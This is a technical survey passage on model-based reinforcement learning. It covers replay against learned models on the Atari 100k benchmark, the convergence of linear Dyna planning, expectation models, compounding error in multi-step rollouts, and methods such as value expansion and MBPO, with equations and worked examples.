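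### Replay against learned models on Atari

Kaiser and colleagues had reported that SimPLe needed less real experience on 26 Atari games than Rainbow, an extended version of DQN that learns from replay. But Rainbow's settings were designed for runs of 50 million steps. In their main experiment, Van Hasselt and colleagues revisited the comparison with a few of these settings changed. Their version of Rainbow updated after every real step instead of every fourth, started replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used 20-step targets instead of 3-step ones. It also used a slightly different network.

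This data-efficient Rainbow took 100,000 real steps per game, about as many as SimPLe. It replayed 3.2 million transitions, while SimPLe drew 15.2 million from its model. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after about 70,000 steps and was roughly 25 per cent ahead at the end. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it won in 17 of the 26 games, although by their printed scores it won in 16. SimPLe was far better in some games, such as Pong, where it scored 5.2 and Rainbow scored −19.3.

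With 5-step targets, Rainbow did much worse, only about matching SimPLe. The experiment is good evidence that the earlier comparison underrated replay. It does not test the two propositions, because neither agent diverged and Rainbow's prioritised sampling, maximum over actions and neural network all fall outside the conditions for guaranteed stability.

That was in 2019, and both kinds of agent have improved a great deal since. The 26 games, with 100,000 steps (about two hours of play) each, became a standard benchmark called Atari 100k. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Because a few games produce very high scores, researchers also report the median and the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

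| Agent | Use of stored or modelled transitions | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF (2023) | replays real transitions | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| Q-learning agent of Chen and colleagues | replays real transitions | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |
| DreamerV3 | learns from model rollouts | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 |
| Simulus (2025) | learns from model rollouts | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 |
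| EASimulus (2026) | learns from model rollouts | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | searches in the model from real states | 2.428 | 1.286 | not reported |

The rows for agents that learn from rollouts come from Peng, Li and colleagues' *From Observations to Events* (2026). They added a second training task to Simulus, predicting which parts of the screen will change, and called the result EASimulus. It was the first agent of its type with an interquartile mean above the human level. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") still scores higher on all three measures, but its lead on the interquartile mean is only 0.04. In 2019 it was reasonable to conclude that replay was the better choice under this budget. By 2026 replay's advantage was small enough to depend on the measure, and EASimulus has a slightly higher mean than Chen and colleagues' agent.

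Replay alone doesn't explain BBF's scores, because DrQ, an earlier agent that also replays real transitions, has an interquartile mean of only 0.280 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. BBF adds a much larger network, periodic resets of part of that network, and up to eight updates per real step. It also trains its network to predict its own internal representation of future states. This "model-free" agent therefore learns something about the dynamics, but it never learns values from predicted transitions.

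Instability is still a problem in recent work on replay agents. Chen and colleagues tested their agent in four games with one to eight updates per real step. More updates improved performance up to a point that varied by game, after which it usually fell. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and computed each target from their average, which made the target network unnecessary. At two updates per step, the ensemble had an interquartile mean of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF, but used about eight times as much compute. A single network of similar total size used 14 times as much and scored only 0.72.

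An agent that searches has the best mean and median in the table. EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first agent to beat the human mean and median on this benchmark, and its successor was still the state of the art in July 2025 according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Before each action, EfficientZero looks ahead in a learned model from the real current state, much as van Hasselt and colleagues recommended. It goes further than they did by also using the search results as value targets. But *EfficientZero V2* (2024) notes that model errors can make these targets inaccurate, especially early in training and for recently collected transitions, so in both cases its agent uses multi-step targets from real rewards instead. The success of search therefore supports planning from real states, but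 it doesn't show that a model should be used only for acting.

Outside Atari, adding modelled transitions to a replay agent has had mixed results. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied Dyna-style methods in simulated robot control. The methods did well on OpenAI Gym tasks, but on most DeepMind Control Suite tasks the modelled transitions made performance significantly worse, even though the two collections have similar tasks and use the same physics engine.

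A high score doesn't mean that an agent's model is accurate, either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the models of five trained agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Simulus had scored 20.8 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, but the new policy trained in its model scored −11.6 in the real game. For STORM, another agent that learns from rollouts, the score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. Four of the five agents were tested on all 26 games, and for each of them the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 games. The pattern is very consistent, although each result comes from a single training run per agent.

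Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model works mainly as a local source of extra data. During normal training, the agent keeps refitting the model to what its current policy encounters, so the model is accurate roughly where the agent uses it. A new policy starts outside that region and gets no such corrections. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no clear trend, so constant refitting is only part of the explanation.

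## Linear models and models that predict averages

In one-step planning with shared weights, the updates can diverge when the distribution of states the model generates differs from the distribution of states the learner updates. A linear model, which works with features instead of states, avoids this problem if its matrix satisfies a certain condition. Given the feature vector $x$ of the current state, the model predicts the average next feature vector as $Fx$ and the average reward as $b^\top x$, where $F$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector. The agent usually fits $F$ and $b$ by least squares to transitions observed under the policy it wants to evaluate.

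### Planning with a matrix

Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, a paper that first appeared in 2008, extended Dyna to such models. A planning step picks a feature vector $x$, which need not belong to any real state, and applies the temporal-difference update to the model's predictions:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,b^\top x + \gamma\, w^\top F x - w^\top x\,\big]\,x.$$

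Every term in the bracket is linear in $x$, so the bracket equals $(b + \gamma F^\top w - w)^\top x$. It is zero for every $x$ at once when $w = b + \gamma F^\top w$, which gives

$$w = (I - \gamma F^\top)^{-1} b.$$

At these weights, a planning update from any vector leaves them unchanged, so the limit doesn't depend on how often the planner picks each vector. With sampled transitions, the errors at the limit cancel only on average, so changing how transitions are sampled can move the limit.

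Convergence depends on the numerical radius of $F$, written $r(F)$, which is the largest value of $u^\top F u$ over all vectors $u$ of length one. Sutton and colleagues prove that the updates converge with probability one if $r(F) \le 1$, the planner draws bounded feature vectors independently and covers every direction of the feature space, and the step sizes shrink in the usual way. Their proof needs only $\gamma\, r(F) < 1$ in place of $r(F) \le 1$. A small step along the average update direction $s$ reduces half the average squared value of the bracket at the rate $s^\top(I - \gamma F)s$, which is positive under this condition. The planner's choice of vectors affects $s$ and how fast the error shrinks, but not whether it shrinks.

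Residual-gradient updates, which replace the final $x$ by $x - \gamma Fx$, require only that $I - \gamma F^\top$ be invertible, which is a weaker condition on the model. They usually need two independent next states, but not here, because the model returns a single average. The two kinds of update also usually have different limits, but here they share one because both reduce the error to exactly zero.

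A small example shows that the two conditions differ. Suppose some episodes start in a state with features (1, 1), move to one with features (3, 0), and end. Others start in a state with features (1, −1), move to one with features (−3, 0), and end. The matrix that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(3x_2, 0)$ predicts all of these transitions perfectly, with (0, 0) representing the end of an episode. Its numerical radius is 1.5. At a discount of 0.99, temporal-difference planning diverges if it starts from (1, 1) nine times in ten and from (1, −1) otherwise, but converges if it starts from (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Residual-gradient planning converges with either mix of starting points.

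When the condition on $F$ holds, the planner's starting vectors can be chosen purely for speed. This allowed Sutton and colleagues to extend prioritised sweeping to features. When the weight of one feature changes a lot, the planner uses $F$ to find features that tend to precede it and updates their weights first. In a 98-state chain, the version that converged fastest with a good model was initially the slowest to learn, because the model was still very noisy after a few episodes and a better planner reached its poor solution sooner. When the experiment began with a well-learned model, the same version was best from the start.

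### The same limit as learning without a model

If the agent fits the model by least squares, planning to convergence gives the same weights as model-free learning with the same features and data. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved this in a few lines. With $X$, $D$ and $P$ as before, and $C = X^\top D X$, the least-squares model is

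$$F^\top = C^{-1} X^\top D P X, \qquad b = C^{-1} X^\top D\, r.$$

Substituting these into $w = b + \gamma F^\top w$ and multiplying by $C$ gives

$$X^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,X\,w = X^\top D\,r.$$

This is the equation for the limit of ordinary temporal-difference learning with linear values. Solving the approximate model exactly therefore gives the same result as approximating the solution of the true process. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), a standard model-free method, solves this equation directly from data. Sutton and colleagues prove that linear Dyna reaches the LSTD solution for any finite set of transitions, provided the features are independent on the data. In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, Vanseijen and Sutton (2015) later found a stronger equivalence, in which a model-based method and a model-free method with replay produce the same values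 at every stage, not only at the end.

Methods with the same limit can converge under different conditions. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) compares temporal-difference learning with fitted Q-iteration, which solves a complete regression each time it refreshes its targets. With linear values and independent features, fitted Q-iteration performs the update $w \leftarrow b + \gamma F^\top w$, which is value iteration inside the linear model. The two methods solve the same equation but multiply its error by different matrices, and the paper shows that convergence of either does not imply convergence of the other. In the example with two kinds of episode, applying $F$ twice gives zero, so value iteration in the model reaches the exact solution in two sweeps from any initial weights, but temporal-difference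 updates on the lopsided mixture of starting states diverge.

### The danger moves to model fitting

In the one-feature example with $p = 0.5$, $F$ is a single number. The average next feature is 1.5 from either state, so least squares gives

$$F = \frac{1.5\,(2 - d)}{4 - 3d},$$

where $d$ is now the share of the training data that starts in state 1. A planning update from feature value $x$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \alpha x^2 (1 - 0.99\,F)$.

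| | Half the data in state 1 | 80% of the data in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted $F$ | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Predicted next feature from state 1 (true average 1.5) | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Predicted next feature from state 2 (true average 1.5) | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared error against the true averages, on the training states | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Planning, with a small step size | converges from any state | diverges from any state |

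With the first model, $w$ shrinks to zero even if the planner keeps updating state 1. With the second, even updates at state 2 make $w$ grow, although they always reduced it when the next states came from the true process. The behavior changes when $d$ passes 0.68, the same threshold as for model-free updates. The proportions of the data still determine whether $w$ shrinks or grows, but they do so when the agent fits the model, before planning starts.

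The training error is 0.225 for both models, so it doesn't indicate whether planning can diverge. Accuracy about single states doesn't indicate this either, since the stable linear model is wrong about both states, whereas planning with the correct averages can diverge.

A stable model can still give inaccurate values. Suppose the reward in each state equals its feature value, so $b = 1$. The true values are 149.5 and 150.5. The stable model has $w = 1/(1 - 0.891) = 9.17$, which gives values of 9.2 and 18.3, and model-free learning on the same data converges to the same inaccurate values. For the unstable model, the formula gives $w = -8.8$. Residual-gradient planning converges to this weight, which makes both values negative even though every reward is positive. Predicted rewards in that model grow by about 11 per cent per step after discounting, so their sum is infinite and the formula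 no longer gives it.

This can happen because the entries of $F$ are not necessarily probabilities, so multiplying by $F$ does not necessarily average existing values. Least squares gives $F$ negative entries, or entries above one, if they fit the features better. In the unstable model, a feature value of 2 becomes 2.25, which no state has, and then 2.53. According to Parr and colleagues, with several features the discounted sum of predicted rewards is finite if the spectral radius of $F$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below $1/\gamma$.

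Sutton and colleagues regard planning as ill posed when features grow forever, because no finite decision process behaves that way. They are right about the process, but a matrix fitted to data from a finite process can still produce such growth. If the data contain states in the proportions in which the evaluated policy visits them in the long run, the matrix's spectral radius is at most one and the features cannot grow forever.

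### Reward error and feature error

Parr and colleagues also use the linear model to explain where value errors come from. The Bellman error of a value estimate is the gap between the estimate and the true expected reward plus discounted estimate at the next state. At the common limit, $Xw = Xb + \gamma XF^\top w$, and therefore

$$\underbrace{r + \gamma P X w - X w}_{\text{Bellman error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(r - X b)}_{\text{reward error}} \;+\; \gamma\,\underbrace{(P X - X F^\top)}_{\text{feature error}}\,w.$$

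If both errors are zero, the values are exact. The values can also be exact when the errors are not both zero, as Parr and colleagues point out with a single feature equal to the true value function. In the machine example, this feature for "always fast" is 12.5 when the machine is running and 10 when it is broken. With the two states weighted equally, least squares gives $b = 0.146$ and $F = 1.067$.

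| | Running | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted reward | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| Reward error | +1.17 | −1.46 |
| True average next feature | 11.88 | 12.50 |
| Predicted next feature | 13.34 | 10.67 |
| Discounted feature error | −1.17 | +1.46 |

The model predicts a reward for a broken machine, and from the running state it predicts a feature value higher than either state has. But these errors cancel in both states, so the weight is exactly 1 and the values are correct. The feature represents the values perfectly, though it would look poor if judged only by the model's predictions.

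At the other extreme, some sets of features predict their own next values exactly, so the feature error is zero and all the remaining error comes from approximating the reward. Eigenvectors of the transition matrix have this property. Parr and colleagues tested them in a 50-state chain, where the eigenvectors did poorly because a small number of them could not represent the reward well.

Recent deep-learning work uses this connection to learn features instead of choosing them. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) restates the equality for learned features and bounds the value error by the effective horizon times the combined reward and feature errors. The paper's agent, MR.Q, trains a network to produce features from which a linear model can easily predict rewards and next features. It then runs model-free learning on those features,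 without planning.

MR.Q drops strict linearity for two reasons. The next features depend on the next action, so the prediction target changes whenever the policy does. Training the features to predict themselves can also make them collapse, because a feature that is zero everywhere is perfectly predictable. MR.Q therefore predicts features of the next state alone, takes them from a slowly updated copy of the network, and uses a nonlinear value function. The convergence guarantee no longer applies, but the agent performed competitively in 118 environments with the same settings. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) starts from the same pair of linear calculations and also uses a nonlinear value function.

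### When an average is enough

A linear model is one kind of expectation model, which returns the average next feature vector instead of a sample or a full distribution. A neural network can also be used as an expectation model. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the value function is linear in the features, planning with the average gives the same value targets as planning with the full distribution. This is because the average of $w^\top x'$ over all next feature vectors $x'$ equals $w^\top$ times their average.

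This no longer works when values are nonlinear in the features. Suppose one action leads to feature vectors (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. If a state is worth 10 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, the next state is worth 10 after the first action and 0 after the second. An expectation model returns the same vector for both actions, so any value function applied to that vector gives both the same next-state value.

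Wan and colleagues suggest adding a third feature for "both present". Its average is 0 after the first action and 0.5 after the second, and the value becomes linear: $10\,(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3)$. They argue that linearity is not much of a restriction, because the features can be complicated functions of the state. However, a person or a training procedure still has to find the right features.

The maximum in Q-learning causes the same problem even when each action's value is linear. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always earn 0. With one feature per state, an expectation model returns the feature vector (0.5,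 0.5), where both actions have an estimated value of −2.5, so the value target is −2.5 instead of 0. Kudashkina and colleagues conclude that planning must update state values. The update then takes the maximum over actions in the current state, after the averaging, so the calculation is correct.

### One matrix per action

A single matrix $F$ describes one policy. To evaluate other policies, the agent needs a separate matrix for each action, and the result then depends on how the planner samples starting states. The evaluated policy may choose different actions in different states, so the choice of starting states determines how often each matrix is used.

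For instance, suppose that the evaluated policy in the one-feature example takes an action with matrix 0.8 in state 1 and an action with matrix 1.1 in state 2. If half of the planning updates start in each state, the effective value of $F$ is

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 4 \cdot 1.1}{0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 4} = 1.04,$$

and planning diverges. If 90 per cent of the updates start in state 1, it is 0.89 and planning converges.

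Planning with the best linear action models generally leads to a different limit than learning from real transitions, even when planning samples states in the same proportions as the data. In a two-state example by Wan and colleagues, the weight converges to 0.953 with the linear models and 8.89 with real data. The best nonlinear expectation model reproduces the real-data limit because it can return the correct average for every feature vector and action. But it also reproduces the instability of off-policy learning. In Baird's counterexample, temporal-difference planning diverged with both linear and nonlinear models.

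Wan and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Dyna, carries the idea of gradient temporal-difference methods over to planning. It minimises a squared measure of the average planning update, which is zero where that update is zero. To do this, it learns an auxiliary matrix $V$ that estimates how the average update depends on the weights, and uses it to correct the direction of each step. Let $\hat x(x,a)$ be the model's predicted next feature vector. The method converges with probability one from any initial weights under these conditions:

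- The planner draws bounded starting features independently from a fixed distribution, and they cover every direction.
- The matrix $\mathbb{E}\big[x\,(x - \gamma\,\hat x(x,a))^\top\big]$ is invertible, so that there is exactly one solution.
- The step sizes for $w$ and $V$ each sum to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

The model may be nonlinear and inaccurate. Its accuracy affects only the limit, which also depends on the planner's sampling. If the model returns the correct averages and the sampling matches the data, the limit is the off-policy LSTD solution. Wan and colleagues' agent approached that solution in a four-room grid and in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

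The guarantee requires extra memory and can slow learning. The number of entries in $V$ is the square of the number of features. In the one-feature example with correct averages and 75 per cent of updates at state 1, Gradient Dyna converges because it reverses the direction of the average step. However, with $V$ already learned and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 1,070 updates to halve the weight.

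### Restricting the model while fitting it

Another approach is to prevent the fitted model from producing growing values. *Pseudo-MDPs and Factored Linear Action Models* (Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2014) drops the requirement that transition weights be probabilities and splits the model into two parts. The first, $R$, compresses a value function into a few numbers, such as the values of some reference states, and planning needs only these numbers. The second, $Q$ (an operator here, not a table of action values), predicts the expected next value for any state and action as a weighted combination of them.

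Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, show that the contraction condition can apply to the compressed problem alone. Their main results assume that $R$ takes the values at chosen reference states, possibly rescaled. If $RQ$, the map from compressed values to compressed values, has norm at most one, value iteration on the compressed values converges at rate $\gamma$, even if the norm of the full map $QR$ exceeds one. For unweighted worst-case errors, the condition on $RQ$ means that the absolute weights used at each reference state sum to at most one, which a fitting procedure can enforce.

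The stable one-feature model illustrates the difference, with state 1 as the only reference state. The model predicts the next value from feature $x$ as $0.9\,x$ times the value of state 1. At state 1 the multiplier is 0.9, so the compressed update is a contraction. At state 2 it is 1.8, so the full update is not a contraction, even after discounting. The iteration still converges because the value of state 2 depends on the value of state 1 but does not affect it.

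Ávila Pires and Szepesvári then bound the reward lost by acting on such a model. With worst-case errors, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big\lVert (P - QR)\,U^* \big\rVert,$$

where $U^*$ is the model's own optimal value function. The model therefore has to predict the expected next value correctly only for this one function. If it does so exactly, $U^*$ also satisfies the true Bellman equation and the resulting policy is optimal. A second form of the bound multiplies only the errors at the reference states by the effective horizon, and counts errors elsewhere roughly once. They also derive versions that weight states by importance or average over them, which suits models trained to reduce average error.

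### Several steps in one update

A linear model can also predict several steps ahead in a single update. Yao, Bhatnagar and Diao, in *Multi-step Linear Dyna-style Planning* (2009), replace the one-step model by

$$F^{(k)} = (\gamma F)^k, \qquad b^{(k)} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (\gamma F^\top)^j\, b,$$

which give the discounted features after $k$ steps and the discounted rewards collected on the way. The solution is the same for every $k$, since applying $w = b + \gamma F^\top w$ repeatedly gives $w = b^{(k)} + (F^{(k)})^\top w$.

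A larger $k$ can speed up planning. In the stable one-feature model, the multiplier on the bootstrapped value falls from 0.891 with one step to 0.32 with ten, so each update removes about six times as much of the weight's error. In the unstable model, the features grow faster than the discount shrinks them, so the multiplier rises from 1.11 to 2.94 and planning diverges faster. Longer targets from real transitions, by contrast, can stop divergence.

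Computing powers of $F$ is slow with many features, so Yao and colleagues also use a faster approximation. It replaces $F^{(k)}$ with a shrunken one-step matrix and adjusts the reward vector to keep the same solution. As $k$ goes to infinity, the next-feature term vanishes and the reward vector becomes the LSTD solution, so planning only reproduces a solution that the agent has already computed.

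When evaluating a fixed policy in a small chain, planning more steps ahead generally sped up learning. In Mountain Car, where the policy changed during learning, agents that planned 5 or 10 steps ahead did better than those that planned 20. The infinite-step version typically failed once or twice in 30 runs. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the changing policy, which makes the model inaccurate, and to planning far ahead, which magnifies the model's errors.

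## Multi-step rollouts and the growth of prediction error

A linear model can predict several steps ahead by raising its transition matrix to a power. With a neural network, the agent has to predict one step, feed the predicted state back in as the next input, and repeat. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that the model itself produced, so an early mistake affects all later predictions. This is called compounding error. It causes some of the failures of long rollouts and is the usual explanation for them, but other failures persist even when the model is perfect.

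### What a longer target trades

A $k$-step value target adds up $k$ predicted rewards and then bootstraps from the last predicted state:

$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k\, V(\hat s_k).$$

As with targets from real transitions, more steps give the current value estimates less weight, but here the rest of the target comes from the model. Let $e$ be the largest error in the value estimates. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the model's one-step error after $j$ predicted steps, meaning the amount by which a one-step target from there would be off if it used the true values. The error of the $k$-step target is then at most

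$$\gamma^k e + \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\epsilon_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\epsilon_{k-1}.$$

Extending the rollout by one step adds $\gamma^k \epsilon_k$ to the bound and removes $\gamma^k(1-\gamma)\,e$, so it lowers the bound only if $\epsilon_k$ is below $(1-\gamma)\,e$. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ and value estimates off by $e = 10$, the model's next one-step error $\epsilon_k$ has to be below 0.1.

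The machine example shows both sides of the trade-off. The model's breakdown probability is again 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the table lists the error of the target for "always fast" in the running state.

| Current value estimates | No rollout | 1 step | 5 steps | Very long rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 too low in both states | −5 | −4.5 | −2.9 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 too low in both states | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

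Early in learning, when the estimates are poor, even this wrong model improves the targets, and longer rollouts improve them more. Later, the model makes the targets worse. If the one-step error were the same everywhere, the bound would always be smallest with either no rollout or an infinitely long one. An intermediate length is best only when $\epsilon_j$ grows along the rollout, as it tends to do when predicted states drift away from the training data.

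This concerns a single target. If an agent with a table of values takes all its targets from the model, the rollout length $k$ doesn't affect the limit, just as in multi-step planning with a linear model. It changes the limit only when the targets mix real and predicted steps.

### How far predicted states drift

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) bounds the distance between predicted and real states after $n$ steps. The bound depends on the model's Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which the model can increase the distance between two inputs. It also depends on the one-step error $\Delta$, the largest distance between the model's next state and the true one from the same state and action. When transitions are random, Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must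 move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that after $n-1$ steps the predicted state is $\delta(n-1)$ away from the real one. Applying the model to both gives outputs at most $K\,\delta(n-1)$ apart. The output for the real state is itself at most $\Delta$ from the true next state. Adding the two distances gives $\delta(n) \le K\,\delta(n-1) + \Delta$, and therefore

$$\delta(n) \;\le\; \Delta\,\big(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}\big).$$

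| Lipschitz constant | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 Δ | 8.8 Δ |
| 1 | 5 Δ | 20 Δ |
| 1.2 | 7.4 Δ | 187 Δ |

If a model of a robot is off by at most one millimetre per step and the Lipschitz constant is 0.9, the prediction stays within 9 millimetres of the true position after 20 steps, and within 10 millimetres however long the rollout runs. With a constant of 1.2, the bound after 20 steps is almost 190 millimetres. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear transitions.

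The same argument works with the real dynamics in place of the model, so $K$ can be the smaller of the two constants. This is a reason to train smooth models, and Asadi and colleagues report that controlling the Lipschitz constant of neural networks helped in their experiments. But if the environment itself is not smooth, a smooth model increases $\Delta$, because it can't reproduce abrupt changes such as the jolt when a foot hits the ground.

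The bound holds for a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy that reacts to the state can change how errors grow. If the next state is $1.2\,s + u$, existing errors grow by 20 per cent per step under fixed actions. Under the policy $u = -0.5\,s$, the next state is $0.7\,s$, so existing errors shrink by 30 per cent per step.

### Linear or exponential growth

A factor of 187 after 20 steps looks very different from the simulation lemma, in which errors only add up over the horizon. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) starts from this contrast. In theory, a model's value error, relative to the largest possible value, grows only linearly with the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Almost no method that learns from single transitions can do better, and popular model-free methods often have a quadratic dependence when the aim is a good policy.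 Yet in practice model-based methods have the reputation for compounding error.

Jiang attributes the problem to the one-step error. The lemma requires the model to misplace little probability, which maximum-likelihood training of a stochastic model achieves given enough data and a suitable model class. But deep reinforcement learning often uses a deterministic network that minimises the squared distance to the observed next state. Such a network can be only slightly off at every step and still put all its probability on the wrong state, in which case the lemma guarantees nothing.

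The mistakes that models make provide some evidence for this. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Talvitie, which showed that learned models of raw pixels easily generate configurations that the real system could never produce, and that these often cause errors to accumulate badly. A model that misplaced one per cent of the probability per step would rarely generate such configurations. By the overlap argument of Lobel and Parr, at least 82 per cent of its probability would still agree with the real process after 20 steps.

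A small squared prediction error is enough to keep the value error small when the values are smooth. Suppose the policy's value in the model changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. If the predicted next state is within $\Delta$ of the true one, the value target is off by at most $\gamma L \Delta$, and adding this up over the horizon gives a value error of at most $\gamma L \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Linear-quadratic control meets this condition, since its values are quadratic in the state. There, minimising squared error is also maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian. Pong does not meet the condition, because the ball covers only a few pixels, so a screen without it is very close to the correct screen in squared distance but can have quite a different value.

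Jiang's bound contains no exponential, but the growth factor $K$ has not really gone away. If rewards change by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, a fixed policy's values satisfy $L \le K_R + \gamma K L$, so $L$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K)$ as long as $\gamma K < 1$. Substituting this gives

$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

which is exactly the value bound that Asadi and colleagues derive from the drift of the states. At a discount of 0.8, changing $K$ from 0.9 to 1.2 makes it seven times larger. At 0.99 a constant of 1.2 gives no bound at all, because differences between states grow faster than the discount shrinks them. So the two accounts agree. Whether the errors add up slowly or explode depends on how sensitive the future is to small changes in the state, and that sensitivity can appear in the predicted states or in the smoothness of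 the values.

### Value expansion

Feinberg and colleagues introduced model-based value expansion in 2018. It uses a rollout only to improve the target for a real transition. The agent takes a stored transition with its observed reward and next state, rolls the model forward $H$ steps from that next state, and bootstraps at the end. With $H = 0$ this is ordinary model-free learning.

Here the rollout length does affect the limit. In the machine example, suppose the stored transitions have the right frequencies but the model has the wrong breakdown probability. Repeated updates for "always fast" converge to 12.5 in the running state with $H = 0$, to 11.59 with $H = 1$, and to 11.14 with a very long rollout. Planning entirely in the model would give 10.71. Starting every target with one real step therefore reduces the error, but each modelled step after it moves the limit further from the true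 value.

A fixed $H$ is therefore a compromise between early and late learning, and between states where the model is good and states where it is poor. STEVE (Buckman et al., 2018) uses an ensemble of networks to compute targets for several rollout lengths, then averages the targets, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. This works to the extent that the networks disagree where they are wrong, because a target looks reliable if they all make the same mistake.

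*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the rollout horizon separately for each state. The error of an $H$-step target is bounded, up to a constant, by the discounted sum of one-step model errors along the rollout. This sum has the same form as a value function with model error in place of reward, so the agent can learn it by standard policy evaluation and stop the rollout when the sum gets too large.

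### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can also learn from the predicted transitions themselves, as in Dyna, instead of improving targets for real transitions. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known modern version, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which has the following steps.

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores the transitions.
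2. At intervals, it retrains an ensemble of networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
3. It draws states from the replay buffer and runs the model for $k$ steps from each, choosing actions with the current policy and a random ensemble member for each prediction.
4. It trains its policy and values on these predicted transitions with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, making 20 to 40 updates per real step.

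Earlier methods often started rollouts at the beginning of the task, so a 1,000-step task needed a 1,000-step rollout. If rollouts branch off from stored states instead, they don't have to be as long as the task.

Janner and colleagues derive an improvement guarantee of the form "real return ≥ return in the model − $C$". If a policy change raises the return in the model by more than $C$, the real return must go up too. Let $\epsilon_{\text{policy}}$ be the largest share of probability by which the new policy's action choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the average share of probability that the model misplaces in states the new policy visits, at the worst time step. With rewards of size at most 1, their bound for $k$-step branched rollouts simplifies to

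$$C = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}\right].$$

The first term is the loss from starting in states that an older policy visited, and the second is the loss from using the model. Inside the bracket, going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_{\text{policy}}$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$. Using the model for even one step is therefore worthwhile only if it misplaces less probability than the policy has shifted. With a discount of 0.99, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the best rollout length is 69 steps.

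However, nobody can measure $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ before running the new policy. If the agent knows only the error on the old policy's data, which training controls, the proof has to add $2\epsilon_{\text{policy}}$ to it, and every extra model step then loosens the bound overall. This version of the bound is therefore tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues measured how quickly a model's error rose as the policy moved away from the data, and used that rate to estimate the error under the new policy. The error rose more slowly for models trained on more data.

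So the justification for using the model is partly empirical, and the guarantee is very weak. In the example above, $C$ is 2,000 without the model and about 1,690 at the best rollout length, but two returns can never differ by more than 200. MBPO also doesn't compute $C$. It makes a fixed number of updates and moves on, and the bound doesn't cover whether those updates converge with neural networks.

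MBPO's results in 2019 were much better than one would expect from the bound. In five trials on the four-legged Ant, a standard simulated-robot task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Giving SAC a similarly high number of updates but no model sped it up only slightly.

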